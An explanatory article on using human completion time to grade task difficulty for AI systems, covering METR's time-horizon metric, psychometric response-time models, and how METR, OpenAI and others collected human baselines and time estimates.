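# Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty for AI systems

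## What does it mean to grade a task by how long a person takes?

In research on AI systems, human time is how long a skilled person takes to complete a task successfully. Evaluators use it to measure difficulty, so a job that takes a programmer eight hours counts as harder than one that takes a minute. The best-known use comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR times people on a fixed collection of tasks, called its task suite, and runs AI systems on the same tasks. It then reports each system's "time horizon", the task length, in human time, at which the system succeeds half the time.

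*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the METR paper that introduced the metric, gives examples of how long tasks take people. Picking the shell script out of four file names (run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md) takes a person 3 seconds. Writing a short program that converts a data file from one format to another takes 56 minutes when the programmer has to infer the conversion rules from sample files. Speeding up a tool for testing trades by writing CUDA kernels (small programs that run on a graphics processor) takes 8 hours.

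### Why not use AI scores?

An AI system's score on an ordinary benchmark is the share of test problems it solves. Developers soon build systems that solve nearly all of them, and someone writes a harder benchmark, whose scores cannot be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the result as a pile of short curves with no long-term trend line. David Rein, who co-wrote the METR paper, told Filan (2026) in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that his team wanted a single vertical axis on which a language model from 2019 and one from 2025 could both appear.

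Researchers could get such an axis by ranking tasks according to which AI systems solve them. Item response theory does something similar for exams, estimating how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues borrowed its mathematics but used human times in place of the estimated difficulties. This matters because a ranking based on AI results can shift whenever someone adds a new system to the sample. It also can't explain why AI systems fail, since "hard" would only mean that AI systems fail at the task.

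AI performance does not affect the human completion times themselves, but it can affect which tasks are timed. Some benchmark builders keep only the questions that the best current models get wrong. METR does not do this, and the people who wrote its shortest tasks did so before seeing any AI attempts. But METR (2026) acknowledged that it mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two, and that some selection bias is possible.

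Filan suggested grading tasks by a rating from 1 to 10, the years of education they call for, or the share of people who succeed at them. Time has some advantages over these measures. Everyone already understands its units, it runs from seconds to months without anyone having to invent new grades at the top, and it puts a file-selection question and a machine learning project on one scale. It also depends less on personal judgment. Rein said that one of his colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks "messy", while other people clearly would. Two observers timing a task with a stopwatch would have less room to disagree. But tasks that take people the same amount of time may not be equally hard for AI systems. Second Thoughts pointed out in 2025 that the models of the day failed almost completely at visual puzzles that people often solve in a few minutes.

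People who train AI systems want a difficulty scale for a different reason. They can get reliable answers to easy problems, because people can solve or check them, but reliable answers to the hardest problems are scarce, expensive or missing. They therefore hope for easy-to-hard generalization, in which a system trained or supervised only on easy problems succeeds on hard ones. To test for it, they need to rank problems by difficulty, train the system on the easier ones and test it on the harder ones. Human completion time could provide that ranking if the tasks that take people longest are also the hard ones.

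### What human time leaves out

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are the time a person takes to do the task. The most common misreading is that an AI system can work on its own for two hours, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its current measurements, rejects. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps. They often write a program in one go where a person would write, run and revise it, and they look fewer things up. METR does not publish the running times, which vary a great deal with the company hosting the model and the software around it. Because the measure does not include the system's running time, a system could in principle be slower than the person and keep the same horizon.

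Hours of labour also differ from elapsed time. For METR, a one-month task is about 167 working hours, roughly what one person works in a month, rather than the 730 or so hours on the calendar. Total labour can overstate a task's length. Solving 1,000 separate maths problems of an hour each takes 1,000 hours of labour, but METR counts it as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could split the problems and finish within the hour. Its model of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR therefore describes the time horizon as an amount of "serial human labor", meaning work in which each step has to wait for the one before.

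Human completion time also doesn't measure how many people can do a task at all. Filan raised this problem with Rein using two examples from mathematics. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and a great many people can do it. Solving a separable differential equation, a standard exercise in a university calculus course, takes about as long for those who know how, but far fewer people do. The two tasks rate about the same on a scale of human time, although most of us would call the second one harder.

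Rein agreed, and said that METR wants to take expertise out of the measure. Many benchmarks already rank AI systems by whether they can solve problems that fewer and fewer people can solve. By that standard the systems looked like geniuses, able to answer questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet they still failed at errands not much harder than booking a flight. He thinks the time experts take comes closer to measuring something like the number of actions a task requires, though he called that notion "mushy" and did not want to claim too much for it. METR's own suite doesn't fully remove expertise. One of its longer tasks asks for two inputs that produce the same output from an altered version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. By Rein's account, the work mostly involves knowing the published attacks and adapting the right one, rather than carrying out a long series of steps.

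METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so a task that nine in ten skilled people fail can still have a short human completion time.

### Why the scale is logarithmic

The eight-hour task takes nearly 10,000 times as long as the three-second task. On a one-metre ruler running from zero to eight hours, the data-conversion task would sit about 12 centimetres along and the shell-script question a tenth of a millimetre from zero. METR therefore uses the logarithm of human time, so that each doubling is a step of the same size. The table shows five of METR's example tasks on both scales.

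| Task | Human time | Doublings above the 3-second task |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script | 3 seconds | 0 |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 4.3 |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 7.5 |
| Convert a data file by inferring the rules | 56 minutes | 10.1 |
| Write CUDA kernels for a trade-testing tool | 8 hours | 13.2 |

People's times also differ by multiples. One competent programmer may take four times as long as another, and a few take far longer. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 2 hours, the ordinary average is 75 minutes, determined mostly by the slower time. The geometric mean (multiply the two times and take the square root) is 60 minutes, double the faster time and half the slower one. METR uses the geometric mean for this reason, and Kwa and colleagues report that it predicts AI success better than the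 ordinary average.

Measuring difficulty by the logarithm of human time assumes that going from one minute to two is as big a step in difficulty as going from four hours to eight. The support for this is empirical. Across METR's suite, the average success rate of AI systems falls in roughly a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Because the scale spans thirteen doublings, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by only one of them. METR relies on this when it argues that errors in the times hardly affect its long-run trend. The argument does not apply to comparing two tasks of 40 and 70 minutes, since an error of that size could reverse their order.

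### Which human?

A human completion time is hard to interpret without knowing who did the task. Rein told Filan that METR could have timed random people off the street, but that their times would have been uninteresting because they don't do this kind of work. METR instead hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. These baseliners' timed attempts, or baselines, set the scale. Experience still affects times within this group. Rein guessed that an experienced data scientist might take a few minutes to write a simple script to process a small data file, while a junior one might take 15 to 30.

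Familiarity with the project matters more. Kwa and colleagues took issues from one of METR's internal code repositories and timed both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. One small bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before it could be merged. The contractors were 5 to 18 times slower, which is about two to four doublings on the scale above. The sample was tiny and came from a single codebase, but such a large gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

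The AI systems did worse on these issues than the maintainers' times would have predicted, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a skilled person who is new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An experienced member of the team might need a fraction of that time.

The same problem came up in the comments on an earlier proposal, Ngo (2023), *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. One commenter observed that the physicist Ed Witten could give one-second answers to string theory questions that were far beyond the AI systems of the time, because he had spent many years building up the intuitions. A one-second completion time leaves out those years. Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who wrote the post, replied that testing AI systems on the very questions an expert has been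 studying is not a fair comparison. He argued that if the task is to do the research, the measurement should be the time the research takes.

### Where the idea came from

Kwa and colleagues trace the idea to two 2020 reports, by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and to Ngo's post. Carlsmith's contribution seems to have been indirect. As Cotra described the work to Filan (2021), Carlsmith estimated the computing power of the human brain, while the notion of an "effective horizon length" came from her own report, which forecast when AI might transform the economy. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also credits Cotra's report with introducing time horizons.

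To estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, Cotra had to decide what counts as one piece of training data. A language model gets feedback immediately after it predicts each word. A system that plays StarCraft, a strategy video game, may play for ten minutes before the game ends and it gets a result. A person may work on a hard maths problem for an hour before checking the answer. The effective horizon length is how long a system must act, step by step, before it gets this kind of feedback. With a longer horizon, each piece of training data takes more computation.

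Cotra distinguished a long horizon from noisy feedback, which a developer can overcome by running more examples in parallel. Parallel work can't shorten a chain in which each step depends on the one before, but a developer can shorten the wait for feedback by rewarding steps along the way. In Cotra's example of making a pot of coffee, the system could get credit for reaching the kitchen. Her horizon measures the cost of training and depends partly on how people set up that training, so two tasks that take a person the same time can have quite different horizons.

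Ngo used completion time to define a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), a system that outperforms most human experts at most mental tasks when each expert has time t per task. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at trivia and recognising objects, a one-hour AGI at exams and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at founding a start-up or making new scientific discoveries. He judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs. Part of his reasoning was that staying coherent for a long time is difficult for both people and AI systems, and that the longer a language model works, the further it drifts from anything in its training data.

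The sharpest objection in the comments was that tasks of the same length differ too much for length to be a very useful measure of difficulty. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new kind of lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) might each take a person a month. The commenter expected AI systems to manage the summary soon but thought language models would never be able to do the research. Ngo conceded that AI systems would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once. His framework implied only that they would do so closer together in time than one would otherwise expect. He also doubted that an AI summary would soon match what a typical expert could write in a month.

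That claim can be checked with enough tasks and enough timed people, and METR's 2025 paper was the first large attempt to quantify it. METR's t is the time that successful people took, whereas Ngo's is a time limit for the human competitors. METR also asked whether a system completes a task half the time, instead of whether it beats most experts. Ngo had in mind most cognitive work, but METR's 170 tasks were nearly all in software and research. Most of them had a human baseline.

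## What do response times say about difficulty in tests for people?

Test designers in psychometrics, the measurement of abilities and other mental traits, were studying how time relates to difficulty decades before anyone timed programmers to grade AI systems. They call a test question an item, and the time someone spends on it the response time. Many now use models that represent an item's difficulty and the time it requires separately, and estimate from the data how closely the two are related.

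### Speed tests and power tests

In 1950 the American psychometrician Harold Gulliksen distinguished pure speed tests from pure power tests (van der Linden, 2009, *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*). A pure speed test has an unlimited supply of questions that everyone can get right, such as adding single digits. Examiners can score it by how long someone takes to answer a fixed number of questions or by how many they answer in a fixed time. A pure power test has a fixed set of questions of varying difficulty and no time limit, so examiners score it only by the number of right answers.

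Most real tests mix speed and power, which causes problems for both scoring rules. On a speed test, a few people will get an easy question wrong, and it is unclear whether their time on it should count the same as everyone else's. On a power test, two people may get the same number right even though one finished in half the time. Wim van der Linden, who developed the most widely used models of response time, asked why we should call those two performances equal.

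In 1937, Louis Thurstone tried to describe speed and power together. He drew a surface showing one person's chance of success, which falls as questions get harder and rises as the person spends more time. He defined a person's ability as the difficulty at which they would have a 50% chance of success with unlimited time. METR's time horizon also marks the point of 50% success, but on a scale of human completion time instead of difficulty.

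In 1960 the Danish statistician Georg Rasch wrote one model for the number of words people misread when reading aloud and another for how fast they read. Each model included a difficulty for the text and an ability for the reader. Rasch thought it reasonable that a text full of unknown words would both produce many mistakes and slow people down. But he doubted that slow readers always make many mistakes, and he left it to later research to find out how far a text's two difficulties "run parallel".

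### How testers define difficulty

The simplest measure of a question's difficulty is the share of people who get it wrong. If 300 students attempt a question and 210 get it right, that share is 30%. It depends on who took the test, because the same question will look easier if the students are in their final year.

Item response theory avoids this by estimating each person's ability and each item's difficulty on a common scale. In its simplest form, which goes back to Rasch, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the two:

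P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% for someone one unit above it and 27% for someone one unit below. Because the model accounts for ability separately, the difficulty estimate does not depend on how strong the test-takers were. *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty* (Yaneva, North and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason testers often prefer this estimate to the share of right answers.

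Neither definition of difficulty includes time. An item is difficult if people get it wrong, whether they took ten seconds or ten minutes.

### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off and have found it in many experiments. In *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*, van der Linden (2005) stresses that the trade-off holds within a single person. Across a group, the people who answer faster can also be more accurate.

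Suppose Priya gets 95% of a test right in 40 minutes, but would get 85% if she rushed through it in 25. Tom gets 70% in an hour, but would get 55% in 40 minutes. Both lose accuracy by hurrying, yet when each works at a comfortable pace, Priya is both faster and more accurate than Tom. Someone who saw only those times and scores would probably conclude, wrongly, that working faster would help them.

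Some psychometricians built the trade-off into item response theory. In 1987 Edward Roskam replaced a person's ability with ability plus the logarithm of the time spent. In his model, doubling the time always raises the chance of success by as much as making the question 0.69 units easier (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Extra time and lower difficulty therefore have interchangeable effects on the chance of success.

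In Roskam's model, anyone can solve any question given enough time. That may be roughly true of adding up numbers, but extra time won't help someone who knows no Russian translate a Russian poem. In 2005 Wang and Hanson proposed a model in which extra time raises the chance of success only up to a ceiling, which depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. They regarded Roskam's model as suitable for speed tests and theirs as suitable for tests that mix speed and power.

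### Time intensity and the lognormal model

David Thissen's 1983 model predicts the logarithm of a person's response time from how slow the person is, how slow the item is, and the gap between the person's ability and the item's difficulty. A harder item usually takes longer, but the model treats an item's slowness separately from its difficulty, so a hard item can still be quick.

Van der Linden dropped ability and difficulty from the prediction altogether. His paper *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, from 2006, has one number for the person and one for the item, plus random variation:

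ln(time of person j on item i) = time intensity of i − speed of j + noise

Time intensity is how much time the item requires. The noise follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and its spread can differ from item to item. The model is called lognormal because the logarithm of the time follows a normal distribution. This suits response times, which can't be negative and include a long tail of very slow answers.

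In this example, a short calculation has a time intensity of 4.09, and a question with a long case description has one of 5.19. Ana works at average speed, which the model sets to 0, and Ben has a speed of 0.69. The table gives the logarithm of the time the model predicts for each person on each item, and the corresponding typical time in seconds.

| | Short calculation (4.09) | Long case description (5.19) |
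|---|---|---|
| Ana (speed 0) | 4.09, or 60 seconds | 5.19, or 180 seconds |
| Ben (speed 0.69) | 3.40, or 30 seconds | 4.50, or 90 seconds |

Subtracting 0.69 from the logarithm of a time halves the time, so Ben is twice as fast as Ana on both items. The case question takes each of them three times as long as the calculation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, about two-thirds of people who work at Ana's speed will take 40 to 90 seconds on the calculation.

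Splitting times this way helps when different people attempt different items. If Ana had done only the calculation and Ben only the case question, their times would have been 60 and 90 seconds, and the case question would have seemed to take one and a half times as long as the calculation instead of three times as long. If enough people answer enough of the same items, the model can detect that Ben is fast and correct for it. Van der Linden argued that this is the only way to measure speed on a test whose items differ in how much work they take. Counting the items someone finishes makes sense only if every item takes about the same time.

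The model also supports METR's use of the geometric mean. If the people timed are of average speed overall, the geometric mean of their times estimates the item's time intensity, converted back into seconds.

The formula does not include whether anyone got the answer right. Adding up a column of 40 numbers has a high time intensity, although most adults can do it. Naming the capital of Australia takes a few seconds, but many people get it wrong.

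### Linking time intensity with difficulty

Van der Linden's hierarchical framework links a model of accuracy and a model of response time without merging them. At the lower level, an item response model uses ability and difficulty to predict whether the answer is right, and a lognormal model uses speed and time intensity to predict how long it takes. The upper level describes how these quantities are related in a population. Ability may correlate with speed across people, and difficulty with time intensity across items.

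This allows analysts to use data to answer the question Rasch left open. They do not have to assume that able people are fast or that hard items are slow, since each correlation can be positive, negative or zero. Van der Linden also described how to use the upper level to make predictions, including predicting the difficulty of items from their time intensities. Anyone who uses human time to rank tasks by difficulty is making a prediction of that kind, usually without estimating the correlation first.

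The framework depends on strong assumptions. One is that each person keeps the same speed and ability throughout the test. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* adds that this assumption tends to be adequate when time limits are generous or absent, since people who are running out of time speed up. Another is that, for a person of known ability and speed answering an item of known difficulty and time intensity, an unusually slow answer is no more or less likely to be right than a faster one. Later researchers have relaxed both assumptions. Mutak (2024), in *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test*, describes one extension, by Fox and Marianti, in which a person's speed changes during the test.

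### How strong is the link?

In 2024 the US National Board of Medical Examiners released 667 retired multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination for the shared task at BEA, a workshop on language technology in education. Teams competed to predict each question's difficulty and response time from its text.

More than 300 students had answered a typical question, all from accredited US and Canadian medical schools and sitting the exam for the first time. The organisers defined difficulty as the share of right answers, rescaled so that higher numbers mean harder questions. Response time was the mean number of seconds students spent on a question, including any time spent when they returned to it.

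*Predicting Item Difficulty and Item Response Time with Scalar-mixed Transformer Encoder Models* (Gombert, Menzel and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.49 between difficulty and response time (0.52 by rank order) across the 466 questions that the organisers released for training. Harder questions took longer on average, but differences in time account for only about a quarter of the variation in difficulty (0.49 squared is 0.24). Gombert and colleagues thought that difficulty probably causes some of the extra time, since people need longer to think, and that other factors must matter too.

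These times are averages over right and wrong answers, so they only approximate time intensity. The students were also a narrow group, able and highly motivated, and most of them got most of the questions right. A correlation tends to look weaker when one of the measures varies little, so a test for schoolchildren of mixed ability might give a higher correlation.

The competition results also show that time and difficulty are different properties. Seventeen teams submitted predictions, which the organisers scored by root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors. They compared these scores with the error from guessing the average for every question. For response time, the best team's error was 23.9 seconds, about a quarter lower than the 31.7 seconds from guessing the average. For difficulty, the best error was 0.299, only 4% lower than the 0.311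 from guessing the average.

A question's text helps a good deal in predicting how long it will take, partly because people have to read it. One team found that the length of the text and the presence of medical terms helped predict time. Neither helps much in predicting whether the student will know the answer. An earlier, larger study of 12,038 questions from the same exam reached a correlation of only 0.32 between predicted and actual difficulty, and *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) still describes difficulty as hard to predict from the question alone.

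Response times provided some information about difficulty that the text lacked. Yaneva and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which adding response times during training improved predictions of difficulty, but adding difficulty did not improve predictions of response time.

### Why the hardest questions can be quick

People tend to take longest over questions near the limit of their own ability. Because they don't slow down steadily as questions get harder, time is a weaker guide to difficulty. A ten-year-old will answer 7 + 5 at once, may spend several minutes on 17 × 24, and will probably give up on a calculus problem within seconds.

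In psychology, the distance-difficulty hypothesis is the idea that response time depends on the gap between person and question. Ferrando and Lorenzo-Seva built it into a 2007 version of Thissen's model for personality questionnaires, in which only the size of the gap matters, not whether the person or the question is higher. Accounts differ on the direction of the effect. Van der Linden describes the hypothesis as predicting longer times at greater distances, the reverse of the pattern in the ten-year-old's case. The model can produce either pattern, depending on the sign of one coefficient. For ability tests, *Faster ≠ Smarter*, a study of children, fits the ten-year-old's pattern. It found that abler children took longer to give wrong answers, especially when the task matched their ability. One explanation is that they keep trying for longer before they settle on an answer.

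A question's average time depends on who is answering it. A question that is far too hard for a group may have a short average time, because most of the group stops trying. The average is longer for people who can just about manage the question, and shorter again for experts.

Guessing also shortens response times. *Test item response time and the response likelihood* (2009) notes that the distribution of response times for an item can have two peaks, and that researchers have explained such patterns as a mixture of different behaviours. Some people work on the question, while others answer almost immediately because they have run out of time or lost interest. The fast group's times are a poor measure of the question's difficulty.

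If 70 out of 100 people work on a question for two minutes each and the other 30 guess after five seconds, the ordinary average is about 86 seconds and the geometric mean is about 46 seconds. The geometric mean is less affected by a few very slow people, but it is much more sensitive to very short times, so people who aren't trying distort it more. Counting only the successful attempts, as METR does, removes most guesses when the task is to write a working program. It would work less well on a multiple-choice test with five options, where one blind guess in five is right.

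### When does taking longer help?

Wrong answers generally take longer than right ones, but this depends on the kind of task. Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014) provide the clearest evidence in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*. They analysed results from 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in Germany who took part in the trial run of PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills. Interviewers brought a laptop to each person's home, and there was no overall time limit.

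The study used 49 reading tasks and 18 problem-solving tasks. In one reading task, people looked through a list of preschool rules to find the latest time children should arrive. In one problem-solving task, they went through a page of search results for job websites and bookmarked every site that required neither registration nor a fee. An average person had a 65% chance of success on an average reading task but only a 33% chance on an average problem-solving task.

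Goldhammer and colleagues then estimated how the chance of success changed with the logarithm of the time taken, controlling for each person's skill and each task's difficulty. The coefficient was −0.61 for reading and +0.56 for problem solving. If the logarithms are natural, someone who took twice as long had odds of success about a third lower on a reading task and nearly 50% higher on a problem-solving task.

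The proposed explanation is that skilled readers recognise words and follow sentences automatically, so they are both fast and accurate. A person who takes a long time to find the arrival time is probably struggling. Comparing job websites takes deliberate steps that nobody can do automatically, and people who skip steps finish early and get it wrong.

Difficulty also changed the effect of response time within each type of task. Taking longer was more strongly associated with failure in easy reading tasks than in hard ones, and most strongly associated with success in the hardest problem-solving tasks. The coefficient was −1.90 for a good reader on an easy task and +0.55 for a poor reader on a hard task, so even in reading, taking longer could go with success when the reader had to work at it. Goldhammer and colleagues also describe a 1990 study of reasoning with figures by Neubauer, who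 found no overall correlation between people's average time and their scores. When he split the tasks by difficulty, the correlation was negative for easy tasks, zero for medium ones and positive for hard ones.

The results do not show that people would do better on reading tasks if someone made them hurry, because the participants chose their own pace and the speed-accuracy trade-off still applies to each of them. The pattern is also less consistent in the wider literature. *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* reports that studies using the hierarchical framework have found positive links between speed and ability for some tasks and negative links for others.

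Goldhammer and colleagues compared people who did the same task, so their findings are compatible with harder tasks taking longer on average, as the medical questions did. The findings do affect the choice of whose times to average. In routine reading, the people who succeed are mostly the quick ones, so leaving out failed attempts makes a task look shorter. Leaving them out in problem solving makes a task look longer. Counting only successful attempts would therefore widen the gap in average time between the two kinds of task.

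### Giving an ability score an outside unit

A practical drawback of item response theory is that its numbers have no natural unit. Adding 5 to everyone's ability and to every item's difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. A parent who hears that their child has a reading ability of 1.3 learns nothing about what the child can read.

The Lexile Framework, used in American schools, measures readers and texts on the same reading scale. A text's measure depends on features such as sentence length and how common its words are. A reader whose score equals a text's measure should understand roughly 75% of it, so a parent or teacher can use the score to choose a book.

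METR borrows from item response theory to express an AI system's ability in hours of human work. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) name the Lexile scale as an earlier example of a similar approach. The Lexile scale works to the extent that long sentences and rare words make texts harder to understand. Nguyen and Fithian argue that the usefulness of time horizons likewise depends on how closely human time corresponds to the difficulty of tasks for AI systems.

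## How are human completion times collected?

The medical licensing times were cheap to collect because hundreds of students were already taking the exam. There is no similar group of programmers all writing the same trading tool. To get a human completion time for a half-day job, researchers have to pay professionals to do it against the clock or settle for an estimate. Estimates are much cheaper, and even METR relies on them for some of its tasks.

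### Timed attempts

Most of METR's tasks of a minute or more come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks. Each comes with written instructions, some starting files, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. Where partial scores are possible, METR sets a target score for the baseliner to aim for, so that every attempt has a definite end and can be timed.

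METR gives baseliners the same software platform and tools as the AI agents (language models connected to tools that let them run commands). It records the baseliners' screens and audio, and reviewers check the recordings for cheating. METR discards attempts in which a baseliner used a prohibited AI tool.

METR pays a bonus for completing the task and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. A contractor paid only by the hour would have little reason to hurry. But the bonuses also made it profitable to give up early on a hard task and move to one with better expected earnings.

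Suppose four people attempt a task. One finishes in 40 minutes, another finishes in 90, the third gives up after two hours, and the fourth finishes in 25 minutes with the help of a forbidden chatbot. METR excludes the last two attempts and takes the geometric mean of the first two times, so the task's human time is 60 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human baselines, which took 2,529 hours. About 250 of these were attempts at tasks that last seconds, so nearly all the hours went into the other 558, which averaged about four and a half hours each. By their count, 148 of 169 tasks had a human baseline. (The suite has 170 tasks, and the count seems to leave out one from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems.) The 21 tasks without a baseline all came from HCAST. The other 76 HCAST tasks had 286 successful attempts, or just under four per task.

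For the other 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time from how long similar tasks had taken and from trial runs in which someone had tested the task without following the full procedure. People had completed every task in the suite at least once, so METR knew that all of them were possible. METR left many of those attempts out of the timing data because its own staff had made them or because the conditions differed.

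To compare the cost of people and AI agents, Kwa and colleagues valued an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, which is a Google engineer's average salary divided by 2,000 working hours. At that rate, an average attempt at one of the longer tasks would cost about $650, and all 2,529 hours would cost about $363,000. These are rough figures, since METR's actual rates may differ and the total leaves out bonuses and the cost of reviewing recordings.

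Timing people gets more expensive as tasks get longer. METR paid the people it timed for up to eight hours per task, although the longest HCAST tasks in its suite take around 30 hours. When METR released a larger suite of 228 tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also revised the human times of 26 tasks that it carried over from the old suite.

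### Timing tasks that take seconds

The shortest HCAST tasks take people about a minute, which is too long for early language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, failed every HCAST task. To measure such models, METR wrote a set of tasks called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), which take people between 1 and 30 seconds. Each is a single step from a software engineer's work, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, deciding which team should investigate an alert, or filling in one word of code.

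METR's usual procedure adds between a few seconds and a few tens of seconds to each measurement. An extra 20 seconds would add about half a percent to a one-hour task, but it would turn a two-second question into a 22-second one, an error of three and a half doublings on METR's logarithmic scale.

METR built a web app to time people on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. The clock started after the person had read the general instructions and stopped as soon as they chose an answer. METR timed its own employees, collecting four attempts at each multiple-choice question and three at each fill-in-the-blank question. People could choose only one answer to a multiple-choice question, so they couldn't click through the options until they found the right one. On fill-in-the-blank questions, they could keep trying until they got the answer right or skipped the question.

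The team wrote 71 of these tasks and dropped any that more than one person failed, which left 66. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, so averaging only successful attempts matters much less for these tasks than for the longer ones.

HCAST times include reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer, while the web app's times leave most of this out. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that these steps took up between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

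### Fixing the time and scoring the result

RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering. In one, people make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In another, they turn GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, into the best chatbot they can. Timing people until they finish doesn't work for these problems because they have no obvious end point. For example, someone could always make the script a little faster.

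For RE-Bench tasks, METR instead gave people eight hours and told them to get the highest score they could. To pass, an AI agent has to match the average score of the people who worked for between seven and nine hours. METR counts all of these as eight-hour tasks.

HCAST measures how long people take to complete each task, whereas RE-Bench gives people a fixed amount of time and scores their work. A harder RE-Bench problem therefore has a lower pass mark instead of a longer human time, so all seven problems sit at the same point on METR's scale, however much they differ in difficulty. Because the pass mark is an average of human scores, some of the people who set it did not reach it. If five people score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the mark is 0.5, and two of them miss it.

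RE-Bench baseliners came from the same pool as the HCAST baseliners and had the same incentives, but METR let them use AI tools. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the human scores, which would make the tasks harder for an AI agent to pass. The time limit on each attempt makes costs predictable. At $143.61 an hour, an eight-hour attempt costs about $1,150.

### Estimates by annotators

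SWE-bench is a benchmark in which AI systems fix real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI hired developers to remove the unfair tasks and in 2024 released a subset of 500 called SWE-bench Verified. The industry used it widely until OpenAI dropped it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), because many of its tests rejected correct answers and AI developers had trained their models on some of the solutions. The time labels in SWE-bench Verified are still a useful example of how to grade hundreds of tasks by difficulty without timing anyone.

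In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI describes having 93 developers with Python experience label 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers assigned to each task. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. They also had time to get to know each codebase, though they weren't necessarily experts in it.

The developers' main job was to judge whether the problem description was clear and the tests were fair. They then used the form in OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* to estimate how long the problem would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. The estimate had to cover understanding the problem, finding a solution and writing the code. Developers chose one of four time brackets, explained their choice, and rated their overall confidence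 in their answers from 1 to 5.

To calculate time horizons from these labels, Kwa and colleagues at METR converted each bracket to the geometric mean of its two ends, using 16 hours as the upper end of the open-ended bracket. Their value for the shortest bracket implies a lower end of one minute.

| Bracket | OpenAI's example | METR's figure | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | Adding a few checks to a function | 3.9 minutes | 196 |
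| 15 minutes to 1 hour | A small change that needs some thought | 30 minutes | 259 |
| 1 to 4 hours | Rewriting much of a function or editing several files | 2 hours | 42 |
| Over 4 hours | An obscure problem that needs a lot of research, with over 100 changed lines | 8 hours | 3 |

About nine in ten tasks fall in the two shortest brackets, although OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, concluded that the benchmark tests whether AI can make simple edits to a codebase.

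The developers had already studied the correct fix and its tests when they estimated how long it would take. An engineer starting from a bug report may spend most of an hour finding the faulty line, and it's easy to underestimate how long that takes once you know where the line is. OpenAI also told the developers to assume that someone had cleared up any ambiguity in the problem.

The imaginary engineer in OpenAI's question has already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase, and the estimate excludes those hours. A METR baseliner who is new to a codebase has to learn it while being timed, which for a ten-minute fix could easily take longer than the fix itself. OpenAI added that the estimates assume someone who can solve the problem, and that it expected a typical engineer to fail at some problems.

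*SPICE*, an outside study by Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025), estimates that OpenAI's labelling took about 2,265 hours and cost more than $170,000. That is roughly 27 minutes per developer per task for all the labels, so the time estimate alone took much less. The work is still slow. Seven of Oliva's team spent 882 hours over seven weeks judging the clarity and tests of 840 similar tasks. Switching to an unfamiliar project often took an annotator up to two hours, and everyone reported burnout.

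### Asking people how long their own work took

Some computer systems log working time automatically. For example, programming contest websites record when each competitor submits a correct solution. But most professional work leaves no such record, and the simplest substitute is to ask the people who do it how long it takes.

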